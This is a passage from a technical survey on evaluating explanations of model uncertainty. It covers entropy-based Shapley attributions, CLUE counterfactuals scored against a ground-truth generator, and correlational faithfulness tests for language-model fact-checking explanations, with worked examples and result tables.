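where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. Suppose the entropy rises from 0.2 to 0.7 bits and the altered feature's score rises by 0.45. That feature then accounts for 90 percent of the increase, and the remaining 10 percent went to features that nobody touched. Some of this remainder may be legitimate if the features interact. A large negative score, by contrast, would be an odd way to identify the source of a rise.

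Measuring the change in $u$ also partly answers Schiller and colleagues' objection that such experiments depend on a belief about where the uncertainty should come from. Only one feature differs between $x$ and $x'$, so that feature causes the whole difference in uncertainty, whatever the model does internally. It may not explain the total uncertainty of $x'$, most of which may have been there before the change and have other causes.

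Bley and colleagues planted the gap in the training data instead. They used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, to train an ensemble of five networks to classify faces as male or female. The training set contained no pictures of people with eyeglasses. They then fine-tuned a copy of the ensemble on the missing pictures. They repeated the experiment with hats. Fine-tuning raised accuracy slightly, from 97.9 to 98.2 percent for eyeglasses and from 98.0 to 98.3 percent for hats.

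For the test, they took the 100 pictures of the omitted kind whose uncertainty fell most after fine-tuning. Outlines of each part of the face were available for 30,000 of the photographs, so they could add up the attribution scores on the glasses, hair, skin and other parts. In the original ensemble, the diagonal scores of their covariance method attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses or the hat, and that part shrank after fine-tuning.

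The comparison before and after fine-tuning is the most useful part of this design because it can expose a method that only marks edges. Such a method would highlight the glasses in the original ensemble, since glasses have sharp edges, but it would draw the same map for the fine-tuned ensemble because the picture is the same. A tester who repeats the experiment should express the scores as a share of each ensemble's total uncertainty. That total falls after fine-tuning, so the raw score on the glasses would fall for any map whose scores add up to the total.

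Selecting the pictures with the largest fall similarly ensures that the missing training data affected the model's uncertainty on them. But it also makes the test easier, and the result may not hold for pictures with a smaller fall. Bley and colleagues tried only one explanation method, so the experiment does not show whether simpler methods would have found the glasses too. It also cannot isolate the glasses completely. Removing every picture with a hat from the training data also removes many outdoor scenes and shaded faces, and some of the uncertainty may come from those.

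### Models whose uncertainty function is known

A tester can remove the ambiguity about the model by explaining a function whose formula is known. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) distinguish between controlled-data checks, which use data with a known structure, and white-box checks, which use a model with a known structure. In their view, only white-box checks avoid defining the truth subjectively or indirectly. A known function doesn't have to be learned, so a wrong answer can only come from the explanation method or from how the tester compares its scores with the formula.

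A simple formula comes from a simulation by Watson and colleagues. The outcome is normally distributed with variance $\exp(\sum_j\gamma_jx_j)$, where each $\gamma_j$ is 1 or −1. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so

$$u(x)=\text{constant}+\tfrac12\sum_j\gamma_jx_j .$$

If the features are independent with mean zero, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is exactly $\tfrac12\gamma_jx_j$. For example, a feature with the value 2 and $\gamma_j=-1$ should get a score of −1. A tester can therefore check the sign and size of each score as well as the ranking.

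Even with a planted source, there is more than one correct attribution when features are correlated. Suppose $u = \tfrac12x_1$, and the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 and are both equal to 2. If the method fills in a missing feature without regard to the other, the Shapley values are 1 and 0. If it fills in the value that the other feature predicts, they are 0.55 and 0.45. Both pairs are exact Shapley values of $u$ under different definitions of a missing feature, but a planted-source test would give them mass accuracies of 1 and 0.55. The tester therefore has to choose the definition before calculating the correct answer.

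In their simulation, Watson and colleagues used the version that accounts for correlations and compared several ways of filling in missing features. No method was best throughout, but most approached the true values as the sample grew, and methods that modelled the correlations tended to do better when the correlations were strong. They estimated the variance from data instead of using the formula, so their simulation tests that estimate as well as the explanation.

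Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, did use the formula itself as the model. Their example is a forecast for four time steps with four independent input features. The first feature affects only the mean, the second and third affect the variance, and the third and fourth affect the correlation between the time steps. The variance at step $t$ is

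$$\sigma_t^2=\exp(0.5\,x_2\,t+0.8\,x_3).$$

By the same reasoning as above, the correct scores for the entropy at step $t$ are $0.25\,t\,x_2$ for the second feature, $0.4\,x_3$ for the third, and zero for the first and fourth. For the input that Koenen and colleagues show, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1, so the second feature's score should grow from 0.25 to 1 over the four steps while the third feature's stays at 0.4, and their plot matches this pattern.

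The fourth feature gets a score of zero at every step, which is correct because it doesn't change any of the variances. But it strongly affects the uncertainty of the forecast as a whole. For this input, neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.92, so the joint entropy of each neighbouring pair is 0.94 lower (in natural-log units) than if the two steps were independent, because knowing one nearly determines the other. Koenen and colleagues' method gives the fourth feature a large negative score for joint entropy. An experimenter who planted this feature as a source of uncertainty and then scored explanations of single steps would mark a correct zero as a failure.

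The method was almost certain to pass this test because Koenen and colleagues calculated the entropies exactly and went through every combination of features. They also show only one input. In a harder comparison in the same paper, they used DeepAR, a neural network for forecasting that provides a formula for the distribution of each step given the earlier ones. They calculated reference values from these formulas, then estimated the same quantities from simulated forecasts alone. One estimator assumed that the forecasts were normally distributed. When DeepAR used a distribution with heavier tails, this estimator's error grew as the number of simulated forecasts increased from 50 to 2,000, because it converged to the wrong value. More computation can therefore make an explanation more stable while moving it further from the correct answer.

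Carmichael and Scheirer ran the largest white-box comparison, though it tested explanations of predictions, not of uncertainty. They applied five explanation methods to 2,000 generated formulas, each a sum of separate terms, some with one feature and some with several. SHAP, the standard implementation of Shapley values, was the most accurate, but all five methods got worse as the number of features and interactions increased. This is discouraging for explanations of uncertainty, where interactions are common. The variance of an ensemble contains products of features even when every member is linear, and the noise formula in the benchmark of Iversen and colleagues also contains them.

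Interactions also complicate the comparison, because a formula containing the term $x_1x_2$ has no single correct score for $x_1$. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up a method's scores for the two features and compare the sum with the value of the whole term. This avoids penalising a reasonable division of the term, but it does not test the division, so an explanation that gave the whole score to $x_1$ would do as well as one that split it evenly.

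White-box tests can use networks trained on real data as well as invented formulas. Carmichael and Scheirer also trained networks on data such as house prices and credit applications, building each network as a sum of smaller networks that see only a few features each. The contribution of each part is therefore known exactly, even though the network learned it from data. On the house prices, the average cosine distance between the explained and true contributions was 0.001 for SHAP and 0.182 for LIME, where zero is a perfect match in direction. A tester could build the variance output of a regression network in the same way. Such networks have fewer interactions between features than ordinary ones, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on an ordinary network, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

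## Testing counterfactual explanations against a known data generator

One uncertain input can have several good counterfactual explanations. Antorán and colleagues found two for a woman in COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal records for predicting reoffending. Their model became certain about her when they changed her prior convictions and the severity of the charge, and also when they changed her sex and age group instead. Scoring both explanations against a single list of planted features would make little sense. A tester can ask whether each new input is truly less ambiguous than the original, but this requires the right answer for an input that nobody has observed. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes the same problem for molecules, where generated examples are rarely in any dataset and checking them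 requires an oracle that can label any molecule. Antorán and colleagues built a substitute for such an oracle by training a generative model on real data and treating it as the truth.

### How CLUE finds a more certain input

CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) searches the short codes of a variational autoencoder instead of changing the input directly, so every candidate is something the autoencoder's decoder can produce. If $g(z)$ is the input decoded from the code $z$, and $x_0$ is the original input, CLUE minimises

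$$\mathcal L(z)=u\big(g(z)\big)+\lambda_x\lVert g(z)-x_0\rVert_1+\lambda_y\,d_y .$$

The middle term is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all features. The last term, $d_y$, measures how much the model's prediction changes. Antorán and colleagues set its weight to zero in their main experiments, so an ambiguous 4 may become a clear 9. The search has five steps:

1. Encode the original input and start from the resulting code.
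2. Decode the code, then compute the model's uncertainty about the decoded input and its distance from the original.
3. Adjust the code in the direction that lowers the sum of the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 3 and at most 35 times, stopping early if the sum hardly falls.
5. Decode the final code.

For tables, the user sees every changed category and every number that moved by at least 15 percentile points. For images, the user sees a map of the pixel differences.

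Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with two other methods. Localised sensitivity takes one step against the gradient of the uncertainty, $x_c=x_0-\eta\nabla u(x_0)$, and uses no generative model. U-FIDO, which they adapted from a method for explaining predictions, learns a mask that keeps some features and replaces the others with the values a generative model expects given the kept ones. It chooses the mask to minimise the uncertainty plus a penalty on how much of the input changes.

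### Why a drop in the model's uncertainty is too easy

CLUE minimises the model's uncertainty, so a fall in uncertainty is evidence only that the search worked. Counterfactuals that change the predicted class have the same problem. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to alter an image of a 9 so that a classifier classified it as a 7. The classifier gave "7" a very high probability each time, although one of the altered images was almost indistinguishable from the original.

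A result from Antorán and colleagues' experiments on real data shows how misleading such a fall can be. They measured the drop in the model's uncertainty and the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest training example:

| Dataset | Drop, sensitivity | Drop, CLUE | Drop, U-FIDO | Distance, sensitivity | Distance, CLUE | Distance, U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 0.003 | 0.092 | 0.077 | 0.482 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
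| COMPAS | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 7.975 | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| Red Wine | 0.481 | 1.409 | 1.307 | 3.317 | 1.274 | 1.223 |
| Credit | 0.224 | 0.147 | 0.017 | 0.770 | 1.025 | 1.863 |
| MNIST | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.409 | 6.903 | 4.374 | 4.887 |

On COMPAS, the single gradient step reduces uncertainty 19 times as much as CLUE does, but the record it produces is far from any real person's. On MNIST, it reduces uncertainty nearly as much as CLUE does by producing speckled images, with bright pixels in places that are black in every real digit.

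Distance to the training data does not always reveal the problem. On Credit, a dataset of loan defaults, the gradient step has both a larger drop and a smaller distance than CLUE. Antorán and colleagues still report a better ratio of drop to distance for CLUE, 0.293 versus 0.121, because they calculated the ratio for each input before averaging. A few counterfactuals very close to a training example can dominate such an average.

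### Using a generator as the truth

The test that Antorán and colleagues proposed has four steps:

1. Train a generative model on a real dataset, so that it learns the joint distribution of inputs and labels. This model is the ground-truth generator.
2. Sample artificial inputs and labels from it, and use them to train the model under test and the autoencoder that CLUE needs.
3. Sample more artificial inputs, select those about which the model is uncertain, and generate a counterfactual for each.
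4. Use the ground-truth generator to score the counterfactuals.

The generator can do this because it provides the true label probabilities for any input, even one that is in no dataset. Antorán and colleagues used a variational autoencoder that can predict any subset of its variables from the others. Ordinary autoencoders often produce poor samples because many random codes fall between the clusters of codes for real inputs. The researchers therefore trained a second autoencoder on the codes to learn which ones are realistic. The model under test was a Bayesian neural network, which keeps many plausible sets of weights (300 for MNIST and 100 for each tabular dataset) and so works as an ensemble.

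They used four measures. In the formulas, $x_c$ is the counterfactual, $H_{gt}$ is the entropy of the label under the generator, and $p_{gt}$ is the density of the input under the generator.

| Measure | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in true entropy | $H_{gt}(x_0)-H_{gt}(x_c)$ | higher |
| Drop in error | $\mathrm{err}(x_0)-\mathrm{err}(x_c)$ | higher |
| Change in log-density | $\min\big(0,\ \log p_{gt}(x_c)-\log p_{gt}(x_0)\big)$ | closer to 0 |
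| L1 distance | $\lVert x_c-x_0\rVert_1$ | lower |

The drop in true entropy applies to aleatoric uncertainty. For regression, the spread of the true outcome replaces the entropy. The log-density measures how realistic the counterfactual is. It is capped at zero, so a counterfactual gets no extra credit for being more typical than the original.

Epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, so the generator cannot supply it. Antorán and colleagues instead measure the model's error against the generator's most likely label. If that label is 9 for an ambiguous digit and the model gives 9 a probability of 0.5, the error, as a cross-entropy, is $-\log_2 0.5=1$ bit. A counterfactual that closes the digit's loop might raise this probability to 0.95 and reduce the error to 0.07 bits. One that adds a speckle pattern might instead raise the model's probability for 4 to 0.99, leaving 0.01 for 9, although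 9 is still the generator's most likely label. The model's entropy would fall even further, but its error would rise to 6.6 bits.

This error is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty because it also includes aleatoric uncertainty. If the model and the generator both give 9 a probability of 0.6, the model has nothing left to learn about the digit, but its error is still 0.74 bits. Changing the digit to an unmistakable 9 would therefore wrongly count as reducing epistemic uncertainty. A tester could avoid this by measuring the divergence between the model's probabilities and the generator's, which is zero whenever they match.

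### The knee-point score

A counterfactual can usually remove more uncertainty by moving further from the original, so a comparison at a single setting would be arbitrary. Antorán and colleagues varied the parameter that controls this trade-off in each method, such as $\lambda_x$ for CLUE. Each setting gives an average gain $G$, which is the drop in true entropy or in error, and an average distance $D$. They divided both by the largest values that CLUE or U-FIDO reached on the dataset and took the setting closest to the ideal of full gain at no distance, which they call the knee point:

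$$s=\min_{\text{settings}}\ \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{G}{G_{\max}}\right)^2+\left(\frac{D}{D_{\max}}\right)^2}.$$

Scores range from 0, the best, to 1, which means no gain at the maximum distance. Leaving the input unchanged gives $G=0$ and $D=0$, so the score is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. A method that gets 80 percent of the maximum gain at 30 percent of the maximum distance scores 0.25. A method whose settings include very small changes can always get close to 0.71, so in practice a score near 0.71 means failure.

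The score is meaningful only relative to the methods being compared, because the maximum values come from those methods. The scores are also somewhat optimistic for every method, because choosing the best setting requires the ground-truth generator, which a user with real data does not have.

### Results on five datasets

Antorán and colleagues explained roughly the most uncertain fifth of the test inputs. The table gives the knee-point scores over three runs, first with $D$ as the L1 distance and then with $D$ as the loss of log-density. The number of features is in brackets.

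| Dataset and uncertainty | L1: sensitivity | L1: CLUE | L1: U-FIDO | Density: sensitivity | Density: CLUE | Density: U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (4), epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | **0.36** | 0.697 | 0.419 | **0** |
| LSAT, aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | **0.51** | 0.672 | 0.070 | **0** |
| COMPAS (7), epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| COMPAS, aleatoric | **0.13** | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.122 | **0.044** | 0.303 |
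| Red Wine (11), epistemic | 0.69 | **0.01** | 0.22 | 0.691 | **0** | 0.224 |
| Red Wine, aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | **0.02** | 0.001 | 0.128 | **0** |
| Credit (23), epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | **0.45** | 0.623 | **0** | 0.233 |
| Credit, aleatoric | 0.50 | **0.29** | 0.63 | 0.454 | **0.009** | 0.628 |
| MNIST (784), epistemic | 0.66 | **0.26** | 0.38 | 0.682 | **0.273** | 0.450 |
| MNIST, aleatoric | 0.68 | **0.27** | 0.50 | 0.698 | **0.146** | 0.516 |

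With the L1 distance, CLUE and U-FIDO each win four of the ten tasks, sensitivity wins one, and all three tie on one. CLUE is clearly ahead on MNIST, while U-FIDO wins both LSAT tasks and one each on Red Wine and Credit. Antorán and colleagues suggest that U-FIDO benefits from leaving features unchanged in small tables but becomes unreliable as the number of features grows. The evidence that it becomes unreliable comes mainly from one image dataset.

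Seven of the ten sensitivity scores are between 0.63 and 0.71, so the gradient step is usually little better than no change. On Red Wine, however, it scores 0.03 for aleatoric uncertainty, better than CLUE and practically equal to U-FIDO, although Antorán and colleagues write that it performs poorly on every dataset except COMPAS.

The three methods tied on COMPAS, but all of them failed, since no setting of any method did better than leaving the person's record unchanged. In a separate experiment, CLUE never changed the predicted class on this dataset. This may partly explain the failure, because making the model more confident in a wrong class increases the error.

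According to the paper's text, CLUE has the best result on 8 of 10 tasks when the log-density is used, but the published scores show at most seven, counting six outright wins and the tie. The caption also lists the L1 distance as one of the two quantities, although the text and the appendix describe a comparison of gain with log-density. CLUE still does better with the log-density than with the L1 distance, as one would expect, since it only proposes inputs its decoder can produce.

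Antorán and colleagues take the real-data results in the earlier table as confirmation that the generator does not bias the test. The two experiments agree on MNIST but not on LSAT, where CLUE has a larger drop in uncertainty and a smaller distance than U-FIDO on real data, yet scores worse on all four generator-based measures. The agreement on MNIST is also limited evidence, because the real-data experiment has no generator and relies again on the drop in the model's own uncertainty.

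### Agreement with the data or with the model

The generator-based test catches adversarial changes by comparing the counterfactual with the data, so it can give a low score to an accurate explanation of a flawed model. For example, the speck in the corner of the clear 7 leaves the classifier split between 7 and 1. A counterfactual that removes the speck identifies the cause exactly, and the classifier becomes certain. But the true entropy was already near zero, so the counterfactual scores near zero on the drop in true entropy. It scores well on the drop in error, because the classifier now gives the right answer.

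An informative counterfactual scores poorly on both measures if it leads the classifier to a wrong answer. Suppose enlarging the speck makes the classifier 99 percent sure of "1". This counterfactual would show a developer that the classifier treats specks as evidence for a 1. But the true entropy would not fall, and the error would rise from 1 bit to 6.6 bits.

Altmeyer and colleagues turned this distinction into two measures for counterfactuals that change the predicted class. Implausibility is the average distance from the counterfactual to real examples of the new class, and unfaithfulness is the average distance to examples generated from the classifier itself. To generate one, they start from a random input and repeatedly adjust it to raise the classifier's score for that class, adding a little noise each time.

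The ECCCo paper compares its own method, which mainly follows the classifier, with REVISE, which searches the codes of an autoencoder as CLUE does. For an ensemble of ordinary networks on California housing data, REVISE had lower implausibility (0.58 compared with 1.94) but higher unfaithfulness (3.96 compared with 3.69). For networks that had also learned to generate inputs, unfaithfulness was almost equal, at 1.39 and 1.40. Using an autoencoder therefore seems to harm faithfulness less when the model has learned a realistic picture of the data. The comparison somewhat favours ECCCo, because its search optimises the same class score that guides how the examples are drawn.

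The generator-based test also does not directly evaluate a model already in use. The tester trains a new model on artificial data, and this model will not have the gaps and quirks that the original acquired from real data. The results are therefore evidence about CLUE as a method, and a hospital could not use them to check an individual CLUE for its own classifier.

The test may also favor CLUE because both CLUE and the ground-truth generator use variational autoencoders. Antorán and colleagues reply that these models are flexible enough that sharing them gives CLUE little advantage, that CLUE's autoencoder never sees the labels, and that U-FIDO would have the same advantage. But sensitivity would not, since it has no generative model. U-FIDO and CLUE may not benefit equally either, because U-FIDO keeps part of the original input, while every value in a CLUE comes from a decoder. Repeating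 the test with a different kind of generator would be more convincing.

The L1 distance raises a similar issue, because CLUE minimises the same distance that the test measures. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn that using the same flawed distance to generate and evaluate counterfactuals can give highly misleading results.

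The quality of the generator needs its own check. *GRAIL* (2026), a paper on explaining time-series models, tests whether held-out observations fall within the generator's predicted quantiles at the right rate. The generator was badly calibrated on the kinds of data where the explanations had the best faithfulness scores. Good faithfulness scores are therefore weak evidence that the generator is good. In Antorán and colleagues' test, this check would compare the generator's label probabilities with real held-out labels, since those probabilities define the true entropy.

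### How researchers scored the later variants

The main successors to CLUE went back to the easier measures. In *δ-CLUE*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) addressed the problem that one input can have many counterfactuals. Their method starts from many points within a distance δ of the original code, keeps each search inside that region and returns the whole set of results. For an uncertain 7, it might return a clear 7 and a clear 9. They evaluated it on the eight most uncertain MNIST test digits, using the model's own uncertainty, the distance from the original and the number of different labels in the set.

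A longer paper, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021), adds a version of CLUE that rewards variety directly, and GLAM-CLUE, which replaces the search with a fixed shift of the code. For uncertain 4s, for example, GLAM-CLUE learns one shift that moves their codes toward those of certain 4s. It takes 0.024 seconds per counterfactual, compared with 4.68 for CLUE. After the shift, the classifier still labelled 98 percent of the digits as 4s, compared with 87 percent for CLUE. GLAM-CLUE's combined score for uncertainty and distance was similar to CLUE's.

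These results support GLAM-CLUE as a fast way to produce inputs the model is certain about, but they are weak evidence that its explanations are faithful. To learn the shift, the basic version uses the model only to sort the training digits into certain and uncertain ones. Every uncertain 4 then gets the same shift, whatever made the model unsure about it. A generator-based test could show whether the shift removes real ambiguity or just makes each digit more typical.

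Sokol and colleagues later tested CLUE in a benchmark with nine tabular datasets and six measures, including distance, realism and stability. CLUE found no counterfactual on some datasets, but the benchmark required a change of predicted class, which CLUE does not search for. This failure is therefore weak evidence of how well CLUE explains uncertainty.

### What re-encoding does by itself

A weak autoencoder can make CLUE look successful before the search begins. If the autoencoder cannot reproduce an unusual stroke in a digit, it replaces the stroke with a more typical one, and the model being explained becomes more certain about the smoother digit.

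The control is to encode and decode the input without optimisation and measure the uncertainty again. Suppose the entropy is 1.2 bits for the original digit, 0.5 after re-encoding and 0.1 for the finished CLUE. Re-encoding accounts for 0.7 bits of the 1.1-bit drop, and the search for only 0.4. The same control works in the generator-based test if the tester also scores the re-encoded input as a competitor.

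Antorán and colleagues ran this control with autoencoders of different capacities. Re-encoding alone removed much of the entropy of uncertain MNIST digits when the autoencoder had low capacity. Higher-capacity autoencoders preserved more of the uncertainty, and their CLUEs reached the same final entropy with smaller changes. Ley and colleagues found that shorter codes made sets of counterfactuals blurrier, less uncertain and more varied. A worse autoencoder can therefore improve two of the scores they used. This problem may also have contributed to CLUE's near-chance local scores on planted noise, because there is no pattern for an autoencoder to compress in 75 independent features.

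Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, treated re-encoding as an explanation method of its own. For each of two datasets, a simulated lunar landscape and German speed-limit signs, they prepared 600 images on which the classifier had low "competency", a score that combines its confidence with the probability that the image resembles the training data. Each image's low competency had one of six known causes: an unfamiliar object or sign, brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation. A counterfactual succeeded if the classifier had high competency on it. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of images with real ones and is lower for more realistic sets.

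| Method | Success, lunar | Success, signs | FID, lunar | FID, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0% | 0% | 10.81 | 29.79 |
| Gradient descent on the pixels | 80.00% | 98.33% | 12.39 | 83.64 |
| Encoding and decoding only | 88.67% | 74.67% | 2.63 | 8.65 |
| Gradient descent on the code, as in CLUE | 98.33% | 100% | 2.61 | 8.48 |

Re-encoding alone accounts for most of the successes, and the search raises the success rate by 10 percentage points on the lunar images and 25 on the signs. Changing the pixels directly succeeds on nearly all the signs but makes the images much less realistic than the low-competency originals, which is the adversarial problem again.

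Re-encoding is a more reasonable explanation here than for an ambiguous digit, because an autoencoder trained only on clean images tends to remove noise or a foreign object. But the success rate is partly circular, because the competency score depends on how well the autoencoder reproduces the image, and the same autoencoder produces the counterfactual.

Pohland and Tomlin also gave the images to a pre-trained language model and asked it for the cause of the low competency. Given only the original image, it was right about 19 percent of the time. When a re-encoded image was added, it was right for 35 percent of the lunar images and 31 percent of the signs. With an image from the full search instead, the figures were 36 and 30 percent. The search raised the classifier's competency, but it did not make the cause easier for the language model to recognise than re-encoding alone did.

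Their data would also support a more direct test. For five of the six causes, they made the low-competency image by altering a clean one, so the correct repair is known. A tester could measure how close each counterfactual comes to the clean image, and whether the search brings it closer than re-encoding does.

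## Testing explanations of uncertainty written in words

Suppose a language model has to judge the claim that vitamin D supplements prevent colds, using two passages supplied by the user. One describes a trial in which people who took the supplements had fewer colds, and the other a trial that found no difference. The model can answer "supports", "refutes" or "neutral", and its predictive uncertainty is the entropy of the three probabilities. A written explanation might attribute the uncertainty to the disagreement between the trials. Such an explanation has no scores to rank, so the main test checks whether it mentions the words that change the entropy.

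Whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy is a separate question. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) found that the small language model Qwen3-4B is overconfident, particularly when asked for a numerical confidence score (*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*). Correcting the score would not show which passage caused the doubt. Some evidence suggests that models also give false reasons for being unsure. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) reports that language models tend to call a query ambiguous and seldom admit that they cannot answer it.

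### From linked phrases to an explanation

The fact-checking method in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, the other CLUE, builds its explanations around pairs of phrases, or spans. This span-guided method has four steps:

1. Compute the entropy of the three answers.
2. Find the attention head in the model's last layer that matters most for the answer. Its weights show how strongly the model links each word to each other word. Use them to find linked pairs of phrases from different parts of the input, such as the claim and a passage.
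3. Ask another model, GPT-4o, to label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. Put the three highest-scoring pairs and their labels into a prompt with three worked examples. The original model then writes its verdict, followed by an explanation of its uncertainty.

A second version also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it cuts the relative weight of all words outside the chosen phrases to one hundredth. Sun and colleagues selected these heads by switching off each head in turn and measuring how much the entropy changed.

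However, Step 2 selects phrases by their importance for the answer. In the earlier example with two linear models, the feature that contributed most to the prediction contributed nothing to the uncertainty. The method could therefore select the wrong phrases, and the explanation would then be unfaithful even if it repeated them accurately.

### Inserting a word and looking for it

Sun and colleagues call their test Entropy-CCT, short for the entropy version of the correlational counterfactual test. It works as follows:

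1. Choose a random noun or verb in the input, and insert a random adjective before the noun or a random adverb before the verb.
2. Run the model on the altered input $X'$ and record the absolute change in entropy, $\Delta u=|u(X)-u(X')|$.
3. Record whether the explanation for the altered input mentions the inserted word.
4. Repeat this for many insertions and correlate the two records.

If $n_1$ explanations mention the inserted word and $n_0$ do not, the correlation is

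$$r=\frac{\overline{\Delta u}_{\text{mentioned}}-\overline{\Delta u}_{\text{not mentioned}}}{\mathrm{Std}(\Delta u)}\sqrt{\frac{n_1n_0}{(n_1+n_0)^2}} .$$

It ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means that the explanations tend to mention the words that change the entropy most.

The following example uses invented numbers. The original entropy is 0.90 bits.

| Inserted word | New entropy | Absolute change | Mentioned |
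|---|---|---|---|
| "rarely" before "prevent" | 0.50 | 0.40 | yes |
| "expired" before "supplements" | 1.20 | 0.30 | yes |
| "large" before "trial" | 0.95 | 0.05 | yes |
| "reportedly" before "found" | 1.15 | 0.25 | no |
| "wooden" before "tablets" | 1.00 | 0.10 | no |
| "quietly" before "measured" | 0.80 | 0.10 | no |

The average change is 0.25 bits for the mentioned words and 0.15 for the others. The standard deviation of all six changes is 0.126, so $r=(0.10/0.126)\times0.5=0.40$. If the explanations had mentioned "reportedly" instead of "large", the score would have been 0.93.

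*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) proposed the correlation as a fix for a simpler test. In that test, which *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes, an explanation fails if inserting a word changes the model's prediction but the explanation does not mention that word. A model can always pass by copying its whole input into the explanation. Copying does not help in the correlational version, because explanations that mention every word do not distinguish influential words from the rest.

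Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on three sets of reasoning questions. They measured the effect of each insertion by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities. When the largest model answered before explaining, its explanations scored 0.411 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.172 for spotting the statement that violates common sense, and 0.083 for multiple-choice common-sense questions. The simpler test had made the multiple-choice explanations look best, with a failure rate of 24 percent. Those explanations mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words mattered, probably because the explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question.

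Replacing the total variation distance with the change in entropy makes the test about uncertainty. Suppose an insertion changes the three probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The total variation distance is 0.6 because the verdict has reversed, but the entropy is unchanged. An explanation of the verdict should mention the inserted word. Entropy-CCT treats the word as irrelevant, which is reasonable if the test is only about how uncertain the model is. But the reasons for the uncertainty may have changed completely, and the test cannot detect that.

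### Scores for fact-checking models

Sun and colleagues used 600 claims from each of two datasets. HealthVer pairs health claims with scientific evidence, and DRUID pairs real-world claims with passages retrieved from the web. Each claim came with two passages and received 12 insertions, for a total of 7,200 insertions per dataset. The baseline prompt also contained three worked examples but asked the model to find the influential phrases itself.

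| Model and dataset | Baseline prompt | Phrases supplied | Phrases supplied, attention steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

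The span-guided method beats the baseline in every row, and steering improves it further. But the baseline scores are negative, so much of the improvement only brings them up to zero. Even at the highest score, 0.102, whether the explanation mentions a word accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance in the entropy changes. The method makes the explanations less misleading, but they are still a poor guide to which inserted words affected the model.

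Sun and colleagues interpret each 0.01 increase in the correlation as an increase of roughly one percentage point in the probability of mentioning an influential word, provided influential and uninfluential words are about equally common. This conversion also depends on how often explanations mention inserted words. If they mention 55 percent of influential words and 45 percent of the others, the correlation is 0.10 and the gap between the rates is 10 points. If the rates are 6 and 2 percent, the correlation is again 0.10, but the gap is only 4 points.

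Four of the six scores with steering are significant at the 1 percent level: all three on DRUID and Qwen's on HealthVer. The significance test treats the 7,200 insertions as independent, although each claim supplies 12 of them. If dependence among insertions from the same claim doubled the variance of the estimate, the test statistic for Qwen on HealthVer would fall from 2.80 to 1.98, below the required 2.58. The statistics on DRUID are all above 8 and would remain well above that threshold.

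Pooling the claims can also create a correlation unrelated to individual words. Suppose a model writes longer explanations for difficult claims, and the entropy on those claims also changes more easily. Mentions and large changes would then occur together even if the model picked the words in its explanations at random. Calculating the correlation within each claim and then averaging across claims would remove this effect.

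The choice of model and input matters about as much as the method. With three passages per claim, Qwen's scores on HealthVer were 0.08 for the baseline, 0.10 with phrases supplied and 0.13 with steering. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason before answering, the corresponding scores with two passages were 0.12, 0.16 and 0.18. Its baseline, which had no help finding phrases, was higher than every span-guided score in the table.

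#### How rare effects and long explanations change the score

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) examined the original correlational test on 75 models and found two weaknesses that the entropy version probably shares. The score depends on how often insertions have an effect, and it tends to be higher for short explanations when effects are rare.

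They showed this with a simplified version in which an insertion either changes the top answer or does not. Let $h$ be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, $f$ the share of uninfluential words that they mention, and $k$ the ratio of influential to uninfluential words. The correlation is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h-f)}{\sqrt{(hk+f)\big((1-h)k+(1-f)\big)}} .$$

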